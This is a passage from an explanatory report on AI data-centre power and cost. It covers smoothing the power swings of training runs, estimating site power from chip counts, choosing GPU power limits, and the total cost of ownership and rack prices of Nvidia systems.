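Nvidia advertises up to 40% more GPUs in the same power budget with its MaxLPS software, which moves power between GPUs and racks as their needs change. That is a vendor's upper figure, and a site that runs one large training job will probably gain much less. Nvidia's published chip counts may already include some of the gain. An example in the MaxLPS documentation sets a fixed maximum of 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU before building cooling. Nvidia's count of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 megawatts allows only 2.5 kilowatts each, so it probably relies on shared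 power or a lower power limit.

### Power swings in training

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs pause computation together whenever they exchange results. Their power draw falls within milliseconds and jumps back when the next step begins. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10–20 megawatts per minute, so it cannot keep up with these swings.

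The frequency of the power swings can also do damage. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements of a large training job in which most of the variation came at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Some generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies close to this range, and a load that keeps varying at such a frequency can build up oscillations and break equipment. Utilities may therefore limit both the size of the swings and how fast a site's demand changes.

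Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that operators often cap the power of a job's GPUs as a precaution until they know how the job behaves. A cap reduces the GPUs' computing output for as long as it lasts. The alternatives smooth the swings in power directly.

| Method | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy calculations during pauses | Less than 3% of training speed, plus energy | Meta's GB200 site |
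| Dummy calculations during pauses | Less than 5% of training speed, plus energy | Tests by Choukse and colleagues |
| Minimum power draw set in the GPU, at 90% of TDP | 10.5% more energy | Simulation by Choukse and colleagues |
| Battery in each rack | $0.35 per watt, or under 1.25% of a GB200 rack's price | 10-kilowatt prototype by Jensen and colleagues |

Dummy calculations fill the dips in power use without raising the peaks, so the same number of chips fits in the power budget. But they slow the chips down, and a 3% slowdown across 86,000 GPUs is equivalent to losing about 2,600 of them. The extra energy matters less, because at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 10.5% more costs at most about $90 a year for a GB200 running at its full 1,200 watts.

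A minimum power draw needs no dummy program, but the GB200's version can't satisfy every utility. The minimum can be set no higher than 90% of TDP, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by 20% of TDP. That is too much for a utility that allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts. Engineers also disagree about how long the feature lasts. Oracle estimates that built-in smoothing on newer Nvidia racks will last one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but say that only real use will show how long it lasts.

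Batteries waste little energy and don't slow the training. In a test by Jensen and colleagues, their rack battery used 19% less energy than dummy calculations. However, the test ran on two old GPUs, and part of the saving came from avoiding a warm-up period. If the prototype's cost holds for full-size racks, which draw more than ten times as much power, paying 1.25% more per rack is better than losing 3% of the speed.

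Choukse and colleagues were less confident that storage alone would be enough. They expected the start and end of a run to need so much capacity that it would cost too much and take up too much space, so they proposed using the GPUs' own controls at those moments. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the battery handled the end of a run using less than 1% of its capacity. A battery that can deliver enough power for a rack holds far more energy than a few seconds of smoothing requires, so the relevant cost is the cost per watt.

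Operators can also install larger batteries at the substation. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists them among the ways to protect the grid, along with synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that steady the grid but leave the swings in the site's power demand unchanged. A substation battery smooths the power the site draws from the grid, but the swings still pass through the wiring inside the site.

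Energy storage can lower the peaks in grid demand as well as fill the dips. Nvidia says the storage in its GB300 power supplies cuts peak grid demand by up to 30%. That doesn't mean 30% more chips will fit in the same power budget, because the storage recharges during pauses. A job that computes for long stretches without pausing would drain it and then draw its full power from the grid.

### Epoch AI's 2.5× multiplier

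Analysts outside a company often do the reverse and estimate power from the number of chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by their TDP, then by 2.5 to cover everything else. By this method, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including about 12 for the chips themselves. The total is close to the peak demand of New York State.

The 2.5 is a rounded product of three factors, which Epoch AI takes mostly from GB200 system specifications. A server needs 1.53 watts for every watt of GPU power. Switches and other IT equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and losses multiply it by another 1.4, for a total of 2.44 watts per watt of GPU power.

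The multiplier therefore converts chip TDP into site power. Meta's 150 megawatts is a figure for IT power, so the matching multiplier leaves out the factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses.

| For a GB200 at 1,200 watts | Epoch AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| IT power ÷ TDP | 1.74 | 1.69 |
| Site power ÷ IT power | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Site power ÷ TDP | 2.44 | 2.03 |

Epoch AI's and Meta's figures agree closely on IT equipment and differ almost entirely in cooling and losses. Counting Meta's IT power as 162 megawatts instead of 150 changes its first two figures to 1.82 and 1.11 but leaves the total at 2.03. In its work on individual data centres, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 to cover cooling and losses for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others. With 1.2, its total falls to 2.09, almost the same as Meta's. For a site like this one, doubling the TDP works better than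 multiplying it by 2.5.

These ratios are for peak load, when cooling works hardest, so they are higher than the average PUE that companies usually publish. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025.

Older servers have a different overhead. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts, or 1.82 times its TDP. Including the other IT equipment raises this to 1,453 watts, within 5% of the 1,389 watts in Meta's plan. Applying the GB200's multiplier to every chip sold therefore gives only a rough total, and the error for a single chip type can be larger than the error in the total.

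The method also assumes that every chip runs at its full TDP. For 150 megawatts of IT power, the same factors predict about 72,000 GB200s, close to Meta's plan for 74,000 at 1,200 watts. Meta installed 83,000 by setting a lower power limit per chip, so an outside analyst using TDP would have undercounted the chips by about one in seven.

The 30 gigawatts are likewise the capacity all those chips would need if they ran at full power at once. Actual consumption is lower because some chips are idle or not yet installed, and many draw less than their TDP.

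### Common errors

Most mistakes in these calculations come from combining two figures that measure different things.

- Site power and IT power differ by the PUE. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that this means IT power. Its central estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Reading the same 1.9 gigawatts as site power would give just over 1 million.
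- Average draw determines the electricity bill, but the number of chips that fit depends on the highest draw the site must sustain. The Uptime Institute (2026), a data-centre research organisation, notes that AI work doesn't usually keep servers near their maximum rating. Brief peaks can still go over it. In the worst cases, the Uptime Institute warns, a system can exceed its power specification by more than 10%.
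- Chip power and server power can differ by almost a factor of two. The 1,275 watts for an H100 already include its share of the server. Multiplying that figure by 2.5 would count the server twice and give 3.2 kilowatts per chip, when Meta's whole site needs about 1.7.
- The name GB200 can mean one GPU or a "superchip" that contains two. A standard Nvidia rack holds 36 superchips, which is 72 GPUs. When industry sources give a number of "GB200 NVL72 chips", Epoch AI finds that they usually mean single GPUs, and so do Meta's figures. Someone who took Meta's 86,000 for superchips would credit the site with twice the compute it has.

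## Setting each chip's power limit

A data centre with a fixed power supply can often do more work by running many chips below full power than by running fewer at full power. Meta's engineers estimated that limiting their GB200s to 960 watts would raise the site's total output by about 10%, because the same supply could power more chips. For an owner with spare power and too few chips, the same limit would reduce total output.

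### Why the last bit of speed takes so much power

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off in time with a clock. Each switch moves a small electric charge, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the supply voltage. The power that goes into switching is therefore proportional to:

**capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency**

Capacitance, the amount of charge the circuits hold per volt, is fixed for a given chip and program. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, because each transistor has less time to switch. If voltage rose in proportion to clock speed, a 10% faster clock would use 33% more switching power.

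*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes the voltage of modern GPUs as flat at low clock speeds and rising steeply near the maximum, so slowing the clock saves the most power near the top of its range. A chip also draws some power at any speed, because current leaks through its transistors and the rest of the circuit board needs electricity. If the chip runs too slowly, it draws this fixed power for longer and uses more energy for the same work.

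The table shows both effects for a hypothetical chip that draws 200 watts of fixed power. Its voltage falls to its minimum, 95% of the full value, when the clock slows to 90% of full speed.

| Clock and speed | Voltage | Switching power (W) | Total power (W) | Work per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 800 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 95% | 650 | 850 | 1.06 |
| 81% | 95% | 585 | 785 | 1.03 |

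Slowing the clock to 90% cuts power by 15% but speed by only 10%. Slowing it further no longer lowers the voltage, so speed falls proportionally more than total power and the chip does less work per joule.

Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, found this pattern on four Nvidia GPUs running molecular simulations and a stress test. Power rose linearly with clock frequency up to a certain point, then increasingly steeply. In their model, the most efficient frequency for arithmetic-heavy work is never below that point, and it is higher when fixed power is larger.

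### What a power limit does, and when it does nothing

By default, a GPU's automatic clock control picks the highest frequency that power and temperature allow, according to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026). When an operator sets a lower power limit and the workload reaches it, the chip's firmware reduces the clock and voltage until average power falls to the limit. Engineers call this adjustment dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS).

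Heavy matrix multiplications reach the power limit even at the factory setting, which is 1,000 watts on a B200. The time a calculation takes is then roughly its energy divided by the power limit, so software that saves energy also saves time. Liu and colleagues rewrote one large multiplication to move less data. Their version took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in Nvidia's library but used 5.6% less energy, so the chip could sustain a higher clock speed and finish about 5% faster.

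A power limit has no effect on a chip that draws less than the limit. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports that average draw ranged from 58% to 97% of TDP on the B200 and from 36% to 95% on its successor, the B300, depending on the image model. Low draw doesn't necessarily mean a chip is efficient. The B300 drew 36% of TDP on a model it ran 5.6 times slower than the B200 did, apparently because it kept waiting between many small calculations.

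Decode spends most of its time waiting for memory, so it often draws less power than any limit an operator would choose. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tried limits from 280 to 700 watts on an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Generating answers of up to about 1,000 tokens drew at most 292 watts, even in batches of 32, and throughput changed by less than 3% across all the limits. To save energy, the researchers had to fix the processor's clock at a lower frequency, which cut decode energy by up to 32% with almost no loss of speed because the memory kept running at its normal rate.

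These tests used small models of about 4 billion weights and software that left the GPU idle more than half the time, so a busy commercial service would draw more power. In tests that combined large batches with long answers, the GPU drew nearly 700 watts on some models, and a 280-watt limit cut throughput by as much as 44%.

A power limit that never takes effect can still be valuable to a site planner, though. If a chip will only handle light decode work, a 300-watt limit guarantees that it needs no more than 300 watts of the power budget, so the planner can install more chips without slowing any of them.

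### Meta's rule for choosing the limit

Ardestani and colleagues turned the choice into a short calculation. Let *p* be the power limit per chip, *f(p)* the performance of one chip at that limit, and *g(p)* its all-in power. A site with a fixed supply holds

**N(p) = total power ÷ g(p)**

chips, so its total throughput is

**T(p) = N(p) × f(p) = total power × f(p) ÷ g(p)**

Because the total power is fixed, the best limit is the one with the highest *f(p)/g(p)*, or performance per all-in watt. Meta's *g(p)* is the chip's power limit plus its share of the power used by the processors, fans and network, which is about the same at any limit. The planners discount the whole sum because the components don't all peak together, but they discount it by the same factor at every limit, so this doesn't affect which limit is best.

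They then projected the results for a GB200.

| Power limit per GPU | Performance per GPU | Site throughput, if only the GPUs used power | Site throughput, as Meta projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 114% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 117% | 106% |

The third column is the performance per GPU divided by its power limit, relative to the 1,200-watt setting. By that measure, 900 watts is better than 1,000, but the order reverses once the calculation includes the rest of the equipment, because each additional GPU also adds network and server power. An operator who considers only the chip's performance per watt will set the limit too low.

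Memory bandwidth is another reason to set the GB200's limit near 1,000 watts. It stays constant between 1,000 and 1,200 watts but is 15% lower at 800 watts. Raising the limit above 1,000 watts therefore mostly speeds up dense arithmetic. Steps that wait for other chips gain little from extra power at any setting.

Meta chose a limit of 960 watts per GPU, which is 80% of TDP. Its plan had room for 16% more GPUs at that limit than at 1,200 watts, each 4% slower, for a gain of about 11% in total computing. The plan's rack power budgets, 49.6 and 56.2 kilowatts, imply a slightly smaller difference in GPU numbers and a gain of 9%, while the engineers report 10% in their final summary.

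All these figures come from simulations of pretraining. Operators have to make such plans 6 to 12 months before a new chip goes on general sale, when they have only limited data from the manufacturer. Once the GB200s were running, the engineers measured the power draw of a training benchmark, found some power to spare and raised the limit to 1,020 watts. This made the expected workloads 2–3% faster.

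Raising the limit didn't contradict the original rule. The ratio *f(p)/g(p)* determines how many chips to install. After installation that number is fixed, so the operator should use the highest limit the electrical equipment can safely support, as long as the extra power still makes the chips faster.

Meta gained about another 2% from software that adjusts the limits as conditions change. When the software has to reduce power, it spreads the cut evenly so that no GPU holds up the whole job. Suppose it must save 10 kilowatts on a job with 100 GPUs. Taking 100 watts from each slows the job slightly. Taking 400 watts from 25 of them saves the same amount but slows the job much more, because the other 75 have to wait for the slower ones.

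### Nvidia's efficiency profiles

Nvidia's own measurements also suggest that about 1,000 watts is a good setting for this generation. Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, tested the B200, which uses the same Blackwell design as the GB200's GPUs but has a TDP of 1,000 watts. Lowering only its clock speed reduced performance by 10% but the data centre's power use by only 5%. They explain that at 1,000 watts the chip already runs at an efficient point on its voltage curve, and that slowing it does not reduce the power used by the equipment around it.

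Nvidia's efficiency profile, called Max-Q, does better by also reducing power to parts the workload barely uses, such as the links between chips. In tests on four language models, it reduced power use by 9–12% and speed by 2–3%. Nvidia's engineers calculate that a power-limited site could use the saved power to add GPUs and raise its throughput by 6–8%. Nvidia was testing its own feature, but the gains are modest and comparable to Meta's.

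The older H100 had more room for efficiency gains. When the engineers allowed larger losses of speed, its performance fell by 3–16% and its performance per watt rose by 12–32%.

### The Joule Point

In *The Joule Point*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) looked for the power limit at which a GPU uses the least energy per inference, meaning one run of a model on an input. They measured 20 models at eight power limits on each of several Nvidia GPUs. The two large GPUs were the A100, with a TDP of 400 watts, and the A10G, with a TDP of 300 watts.

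They found that one formula fits the measurements well:

**P = P₀ + aθ^β**

*P* is the GPU's power, and *θ* is its speed as a share of its maximum for that model. *P₀* is the fixed power, *a* scales the part that grows with speed, and *β* sets how steeply that part grows. The median *β* for the A100 was 5.2 in one set of tests, so running 10% slower would cut the variable part of its power by 42%. The exact values of *β* are uncertain because almost a quarter of the fits hit the upper bound of 8 that the researchers set.

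Energy per inference is proportional to power divided by speed:

**E ∝ P₀/θ + aθ^(β−1)**

The first term falls as the chip speeds up and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

**−P₀/θ² + a(β−1)θ^(β−2) = 0**

Multiplying by *θ²* and rearranging gives *aθ^β = P₀/(β−1)*. At the optimum, then, the variable power equals the fixed power divided by *β* − 1. Adding the fixed power back gives the total:

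**P\* = P₀ × β/(β−1)**

The Joule Point is the power limit at which a GPU uses the least energy. For an A100 with a fixed power of 120 watts and a *β* of 5.2, the formula predicts a Joule Point of about 149 watts, or 37% of TDP. The measured optimum was higher, at 46%, and the researchers base their recommended limit on the measurements. The formula is mainly useful for explaining why the optimum varies so little across the 20 models, since a fully loaded GPU has almost the same fixed power with each of them.

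| | A100 | A10G |
|---|---|---|
| Best power limit (share of TDP) | 46% | 43% |
| Energy saved per inference | 29% | 31% |
| Chips needed for the same throughput | 1.24 times | 1.22 times |
| Time per request | 1.24 times | 1.22 times |
| Average energy penalty for using one limit for all models | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Slowing each chip raises the time per request and the number of chips needed by the same factor. A chip that takes 1.24 times as long per request does 1/1.24 as much work in an hour, so the owner needs 1.24 times as many chips to do the same work.

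The table includes only the electricity that reaches the GPU board. When Apartsin and Aperstein added 100 to 200 watts per GPU for the rest of the server, the best power limit rose to about 57% of TDP on the A100 and 52% on the A10G. The energy savings fell to 12–18% on the A100 and 10–16% on the A10G.

At a power-limited site, an energy saving multiplies throughput by 1 divided by the share of energy that remains, so saving 12–18% means 14–22% more work from the same power. The researchers also report a 50% gain for one image model on A100s with a 1-megawatt supply, but they assume the GPUs get the whole megawatt, leaving nothing for servers, network or cooling.

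### Why the optimum is 46% in one case and 80% in the other

Much of the difference comes from what each calculation counts as power. Apartsin and Aperstein's 46% limit minimises the GPU board's energy use, while Meta's 80% limit maximises performance per all-in watt. In Apartsin and Aperstein's formula, if each chip needs another *F* watts of equipment around it, the chip's best power limit rises by *F*/(*β* − 1). With a *β* of 5.2, every 100 watts of other equipment raises an A100's best limit by 24 watts, or 6% of its TDP.

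At Meta's site, each GPU's share of the IT power includes about 780 watts beyond the GPU's own 960, which is 65% of the GB200's TDP. The same proportion would add 260 watts to an A100 and raise its best limit from 46% to about 61%. By this rough estimate, the extra power accounts for a little under half of the gap.

The workloads explain some of the rest. Meta planned for pretraining, which keeps the chips close to their power limits. In the Joule Point study, 15 of the 20 models were convolutional networks, an older type of image model, and only one test used a language model. The savings in the table imply that an A100 without a lower limit drew only about 80% of TDP on these models, so a limit of 46% of TDP was about 57% of what the chip had been drawing.

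The chips also differ, so a percentage of TDP that works well for one is a poor guide for another. An A100's voltage curve may not resemble a GB200's, and a GB200 starts to lose memory bandwidth somewhere below 1,000 watts. The manufacturer also sets each chip's TDP, so the same wattage can be a different percentage on different chips. Meta's 960-watt limit is 80% of a GB200's TDP but would be 96% of a B200's.

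### Different limits for prefill and decode

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how a Blackwell chip responds to lower power limits during inference. The study covered AI agents, reasoning and ordinary chat on a server with two RTX PRO 6000 cards, each with a maximum of 600 watts. The power-limit tests covered only reasoning and chat, using a model with 27 billion weights.

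| Limit per GPU | One reasoning request at a time | Chat requests, four per second |
|---|---|---|
| 500–600 W | About 48 tokens per second; limit has no effect | Not the most efficient setting |
| 400 W | About 48 tokens per second, at lower power | 1.22 joules per token |
| 300 W | 3.1 times slower, 2.5 times the energy per token | 1.17 joules per token, the lowest measured |

With one request at a time, each card drew about 420 watts, so the 400-watt limit saved a little power without reducing speed. At 300 watts, decode speed fell sharply. The chat requests, which the server processed in batches, used the least energy per token at the 300-watt limit.

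Luo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the GPU lowering its clock, but they don't explain why it didn't happen with batched requests. They tested only one server, in steps of 100 watts, so the collapse could begin anywhere between 300 and 400 watts. An operator would need to test smaller steps, since a limit slightly too low can do far more harm than one slightly too high.

Prefill speeds up more than decode when a chip is given more power. Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation for Inference*, varied the power limit on an AMD MI300X from 400 to 750 watts while it ran a model with 8 billion weights. At 750 watts, prefill was up to 1.8 times as fast as at 400. Decode was 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, and its gains levelled off around 600 watts.

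At a power-limited site, if the chip draws its full limit, a 1.8-fold gain in prefill speed justifies a 750-watt limit over a 400-watt one under Meta's rule when the rest of the server adds more than about 40 watts per GPU, as any real server does. For decode, with a gain of 1.3 to 1.5, the other equipment would have to add between 300 and 770 watts per GPU to justify the higher limit. A low limit can therefore be right for decode and wrong for prefill on the same chip, even where power is scarce.

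Operators who run the two stages on separate chips can use this difference by giving each stage its own power limit. Jiang and colleagues gave a server with eight GPUs a total of 4,800 watts, 20% less than its maximum. An even split gives each GPU 600 watts, but the same total can give four prefill GPUs 750 watts each and four decode GPUs 450 watts each. Software that moved power and GPUs between the stages as demand changed allowed up to twice as many requests to meet their response-time targets at peak load as a fixed assignment did.

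Strict deadlines also weaken the case for using one limit for every model. Apartsin and Aperstein calculated what would happen if 18 A100s, each running a different model, had to share 60% of their combined TDP. They counted a job as on time if it took at most 10% longer than at full power. Six of the 18 jobs were on time when every GPU had the same limit, compared with 16 when each GPU had its own.

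Operators can set much lower power limits on racks that run inference. Nvidia reports that its MaxLPS software let a GB200 rack serve a language model at the same speed with a power budget of 90 kilowatts instead of 125, enough to fit 39% more racks into the same power supply. The lower budget is about 1,250 watts per GPU, including the rack's other equipment, compared with nearly 1,400 in Meta's plan for training.

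### When full power is the better choice

A lower power limit helps when the owner can use the power it frees. If chips are scarce and power is not, the number of chips is fixed, and the owner should maximise *f(p)* alone. An A100 at its Joule Point does 19% less work than at full power, and a supply-limited owner would have no other chips to run on the saved electricity to make up the loss.

The same applies when something inside the building, such as floor space or network ports, limits the number of chips. Meta's planners included a maximum for both in their formula. Once a site reaches a maximum, any remaining power should go to the chips already there.

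For an owner limited by money, the drawback is the cost of the extra chips. Meta's plan needed 16% more GPUs for about 11% more throughput, so GPU spending per unit of computing rose by about 4%. The electricity savings would offset little of this, because electricity is a small part of the total cost. In the Joule Point study, matching the original throughput takes 22–24% more chips.

Response time can also justify full power. Adding chips restores the site's total throughput but doesn't make any single request faster, so users waiting for an answer notice the delay. The acceptable delay depends on how much speed is worth. Apartsin and Aperstein calculated how much energy an A100 would save if the operator accepted a 5% loss in the value of its service. The median saving was 13% where every gain in speed has value and 28% where only meeting a deadline counts.

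The choice is simpler for operators limited by demand, because their chips are idle some of the time. They can lower each chip's power limit without buying more chips, as long as requests still finish on time.

Nvidia calls the highest power setting MaxP and recommends it when maximum throughput matters and the site has enough power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that the company raised the Rubin GPU's limit from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. The article argues that the largest cloud companies, if they can supply the power, may prefer fewer, faster GPUs because a job spread over fewer chips puts less load on the network. A higher limit also lets Nvidia sell more of the chips it makes, since some need a higher voltage, and therefore more power, to reach their rated speed.

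### Why customers who pay by the hour want full power

Cloud companies usually rent out GPUs by the hour, regardless of how much power they draw. A customer who lowers the power limit on a rented A100 to its Joule Point needs 1.24 times as many hours for the same work. A job that took 100 hours now takes 124, so at an assumed price of $1 per hour, the bill rises from $100 to $124. The cloud company keeps the savings on electricity.

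Passing those savings on would not persuade the customer to accept a lower limit. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an A100 running at its full 400 watts for 100 hours uses $3.20 of electricity, so even refunding all of it would cover only a fraction of the extra $24. Apartsin and Aperstein calculate that a $12,000 A100 would have to run for about 43 years before its electricity cost as much as the chip. They conclude that charging customers for energy at ordinary prices gives them too little incentive to lower the limit, and that hourly billing is the main obstacle.

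A company that runs its own models on its own chips has a different incentive, because it pays for both the hardware and the power. If its site is power-limited, it also keeps the additional throughput.

A cloud company with a power-limited site could share that gain with customers by offering slower GPUs at a discount. Since an A100 at its Joule Point does 81% of the work per hour, the hourly price would have to fall by at least 19% for customers to pay no more for the same work. The company could profit because the site would deliver more computing, but only if the extra revenue covered the cost of the additional chips. Customers who need fast responses would probably choose full power.

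## Working out how much compute a sum of money buys

A gigawatt of Nvidia GB200s costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, of which about 7% goes to electricity. Most of the rest pays for equipment that the owner buys up front and has to replace within a few years. The price of computing therefore depends mainly on what the hardware costs, how long it stays in use and how heavily it is used.

### Total cost of ownership

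Total cost of ownership (TCO) is everything an owner spends on a computing system over its life. Four steps turn it into a price for compute:

1. List the capital costs, which include servers, network equipment, the building, the substation and land.
2. Spread each purchase over its years of use, including the cost of capital. The result is its annualised cost.
3. Add the yearly running costs, such as electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and water.
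4. Divide the total by the compute the system delivers in a year. Dividing by the number of chips instead gives the all-in cost per chip.

The second step uses the capital recovery factor (CRF):

**CRF = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

Here *r* is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and *n* is the number of years of use. Multiplying a purchase price by the CRF gives its annualised cost. At a cost of capital of 6.4%, the CRF is 0.24 for five years, so a $1 million server costs $240,000 a year. Dividing the price by five gives $200,000, which leaves out the cost of capital. The CRF is 0.38 for three years of use and 0.18 for seven.

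### Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre

In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled a typical US data centre that a large cloud company owns and fills with GB200s. It has 1 gigawatt of IT power and takes all its electricity from the grid. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it would cost $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

To convert the $38 billion into an annual cost, Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers and network equipment by 0.24 and the price of the longer-lived facilities by 0.13. Land doesn't wear out, so its annual cost is only the return that money could have earned elsewhere. The total is about $8.5 million per megawatt per year.

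| | Billion dollars per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.1 | 60% |
| Network, buildings, substations and land | 2.5 | 29% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
| Other running costs | 0.3 | 4% |
| Total | 8.5 | 100% |

The two factors imply that servers and network equipment make up about $24 billion of the $38 billion. That is 64% of the purchase bill but 76% of the annualised capital cost, because this equipment wears out or becomes outdated sooner than the building.

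The electricity cost for each megawatt of IT power follows from four inputs:

**71% × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per megawatt-hour = $0.59 million per year**

The 71% is the average share of IT power capacity in use, not the chips' utilisation. The 1.14 is the PUE. The electricity price of $83.40 per megawatt-hour (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour) is an average of US industrial prices, weighted towards states with many data-centre projects.

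The next table compares a few changes. The last row is a separate example that assumes the electricity bill stays the same when the chips do less useful work.

| Change | Annual cost (billion dollars) | Cost per operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Electricity price doubles | 9.1 | 1.07 |
| IT equipment lasts three years | 13 | 1.53 |
| IT equipment lasts seven years | 7 | 0.82 |
| Utilisation falls from 40% to 30% | 8.5 | 1.33 |

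Electricity would have to cost about 72 cents per kilowatt-hour before the owner spent as much on it as on servers. Free electricity would save the owner no more than a 12% discount on the servers would.

Epoch AI estimated $13 billion for the shorter, three-year life and $7 billion for the longer one. Recalculating from its rounded factors gives closer to $12 billion for three years, so the size of the increase is approximate. The cost model also leaves out on-site power plants, which would probably raise the facility's cost and could change its energy price.

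### From dollars to operations

Meta's plan for GB200s at full power allowed about 2 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, so a gigawatt would power about 500,000 GPUs. Dividing $8.5 billion a year by that number gives an all-in cost of $17,000 per GPU per year, or $1.94 per hour. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives a similar owner's cost of $1.84 per hour, based on SemiAnalysis' own cost model.

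A GB200 has a dense 16-bit speed of 2.5 petaFLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it delivers 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a dollar buys about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations and $1 million buys 1.9 × 10²⁴.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at six per weight for each token. That run would cost the owner $3.4 million, or $6.8 million at 20% utilisation, which is closer to what some large runs have achieved. Neither figure includes staff, failed experiments or the extra operations for attention.

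### Prices of current systems

GB200 prices are out of date for most new purchases. Nvidia sells its current systems mainly as racks of 72 GPUs, and the price of a rack has risen with each generation.

The best evidence for the GB300's price comes from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investor's newsletter whose author reviewed recent purchase orders. They show a price of just under $5.0 million per rack for small orders. Installing a rack in an existing building brings the total to $5.7 million.

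Vera Rubin, the next generation, costs more, though sources disagree about how much. A buyer told The Information in July that a rack costs $7–8 million, according to 鲍's *媒体实探英伟达Rubin*. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* describes a higher estimate by the research firm Bernstein, which expects memory to become far more expensive by the time Nvidia ships these racks in large numbers.

| Rack of 72 GPUs | Price (million dollars) | Basis |
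|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2.8–3.4 | Industry source, Tom's Hardware |
| GB300 | 5.0 | Purchase orders, Data Gravity |
| GB300 | 6–6.5 | Industry source, Tom's Hardware |
| Vera Rubin | 7–8 | Buyer, 鲍 |
| Vera Rubin | 7.8 | Morgan Stanley estimate, Tom's Hardware |
| Vera Rubin | 9.1 | Bernstein estimate with 2027 memory prices, 卜 |

Bernstein estimates that a whole Vera Rubin site costs $47.3 billion per gigawatt, up from $40.5 billion for the previous generation. Bernstein's gigawatt covers the whole site, and only 78% of that power reaches the racks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's $38 billion. Per gigawatt of rack power, the Vera Rubin site costs about $60 billion.

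Applying Epoch AI's factors, electricity price and 71% load to Bernstein's figures gives a cost of about $10.5 billion a year, of which electricity is only 5%. Bernstein's gigawatt holds about 256,000 GPUs, so each costs $4.70 per hour. Ibarra and colleagues estimate $3.57, a quarter less. A Rubin GPU's rated 8-bit speed is 3.5 times a GB200's, so a dollar buys 1.4 to 1.8 times as many rated operations on Rubin as on a GB200, depending on which estimate is right.

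The gain in tokens can be larger. Ibarra and colleagues compared early Vera Rubin results from the cloud company CoreWeave with their own July measurements of the GB200. When each user received up to 100 tokens per second, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as many tokens on Rubin as on the GB200. At 200 to 250 tokens per second, it bought three times as many, because the GB200 loses much of its output when batches have to be small. CoreWeave ran the test on a pre-production rack with an older model, DeepSeek R1, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results.

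Owners pay for idle hours too, so a chip costs more per hour of use when it is busy less often. Data Gravity calculates that a GB300 costs $2.88 per hour of use when it is busy 80% of the time, and $3.84 when it is busy 60%. These figures spread the price of the rack evenly over five years and omit the cost of capital. Including it, with a capital recovery factor (CRF) of 0.24, raises the 80% figure to $3.33, so omitting it makes the chip look about 14% cheaper than it is.

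### Production cost and the seller's margin

A GPU sells for several times what it costs to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80% of the B200's price as gross margin, which implies a price near $32,000.

High-bandwidth memory is the largest production cost, at $2,900. Packaging, which joins the processor and memory in one module, costs another $1,100. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounts for less than 15% of the total. Epoch AI also includes the cost of modules that fail testing, since the manufacturer can't recover their processor dies or memory. The estimate leaves out research and development, software and everything outside the module.

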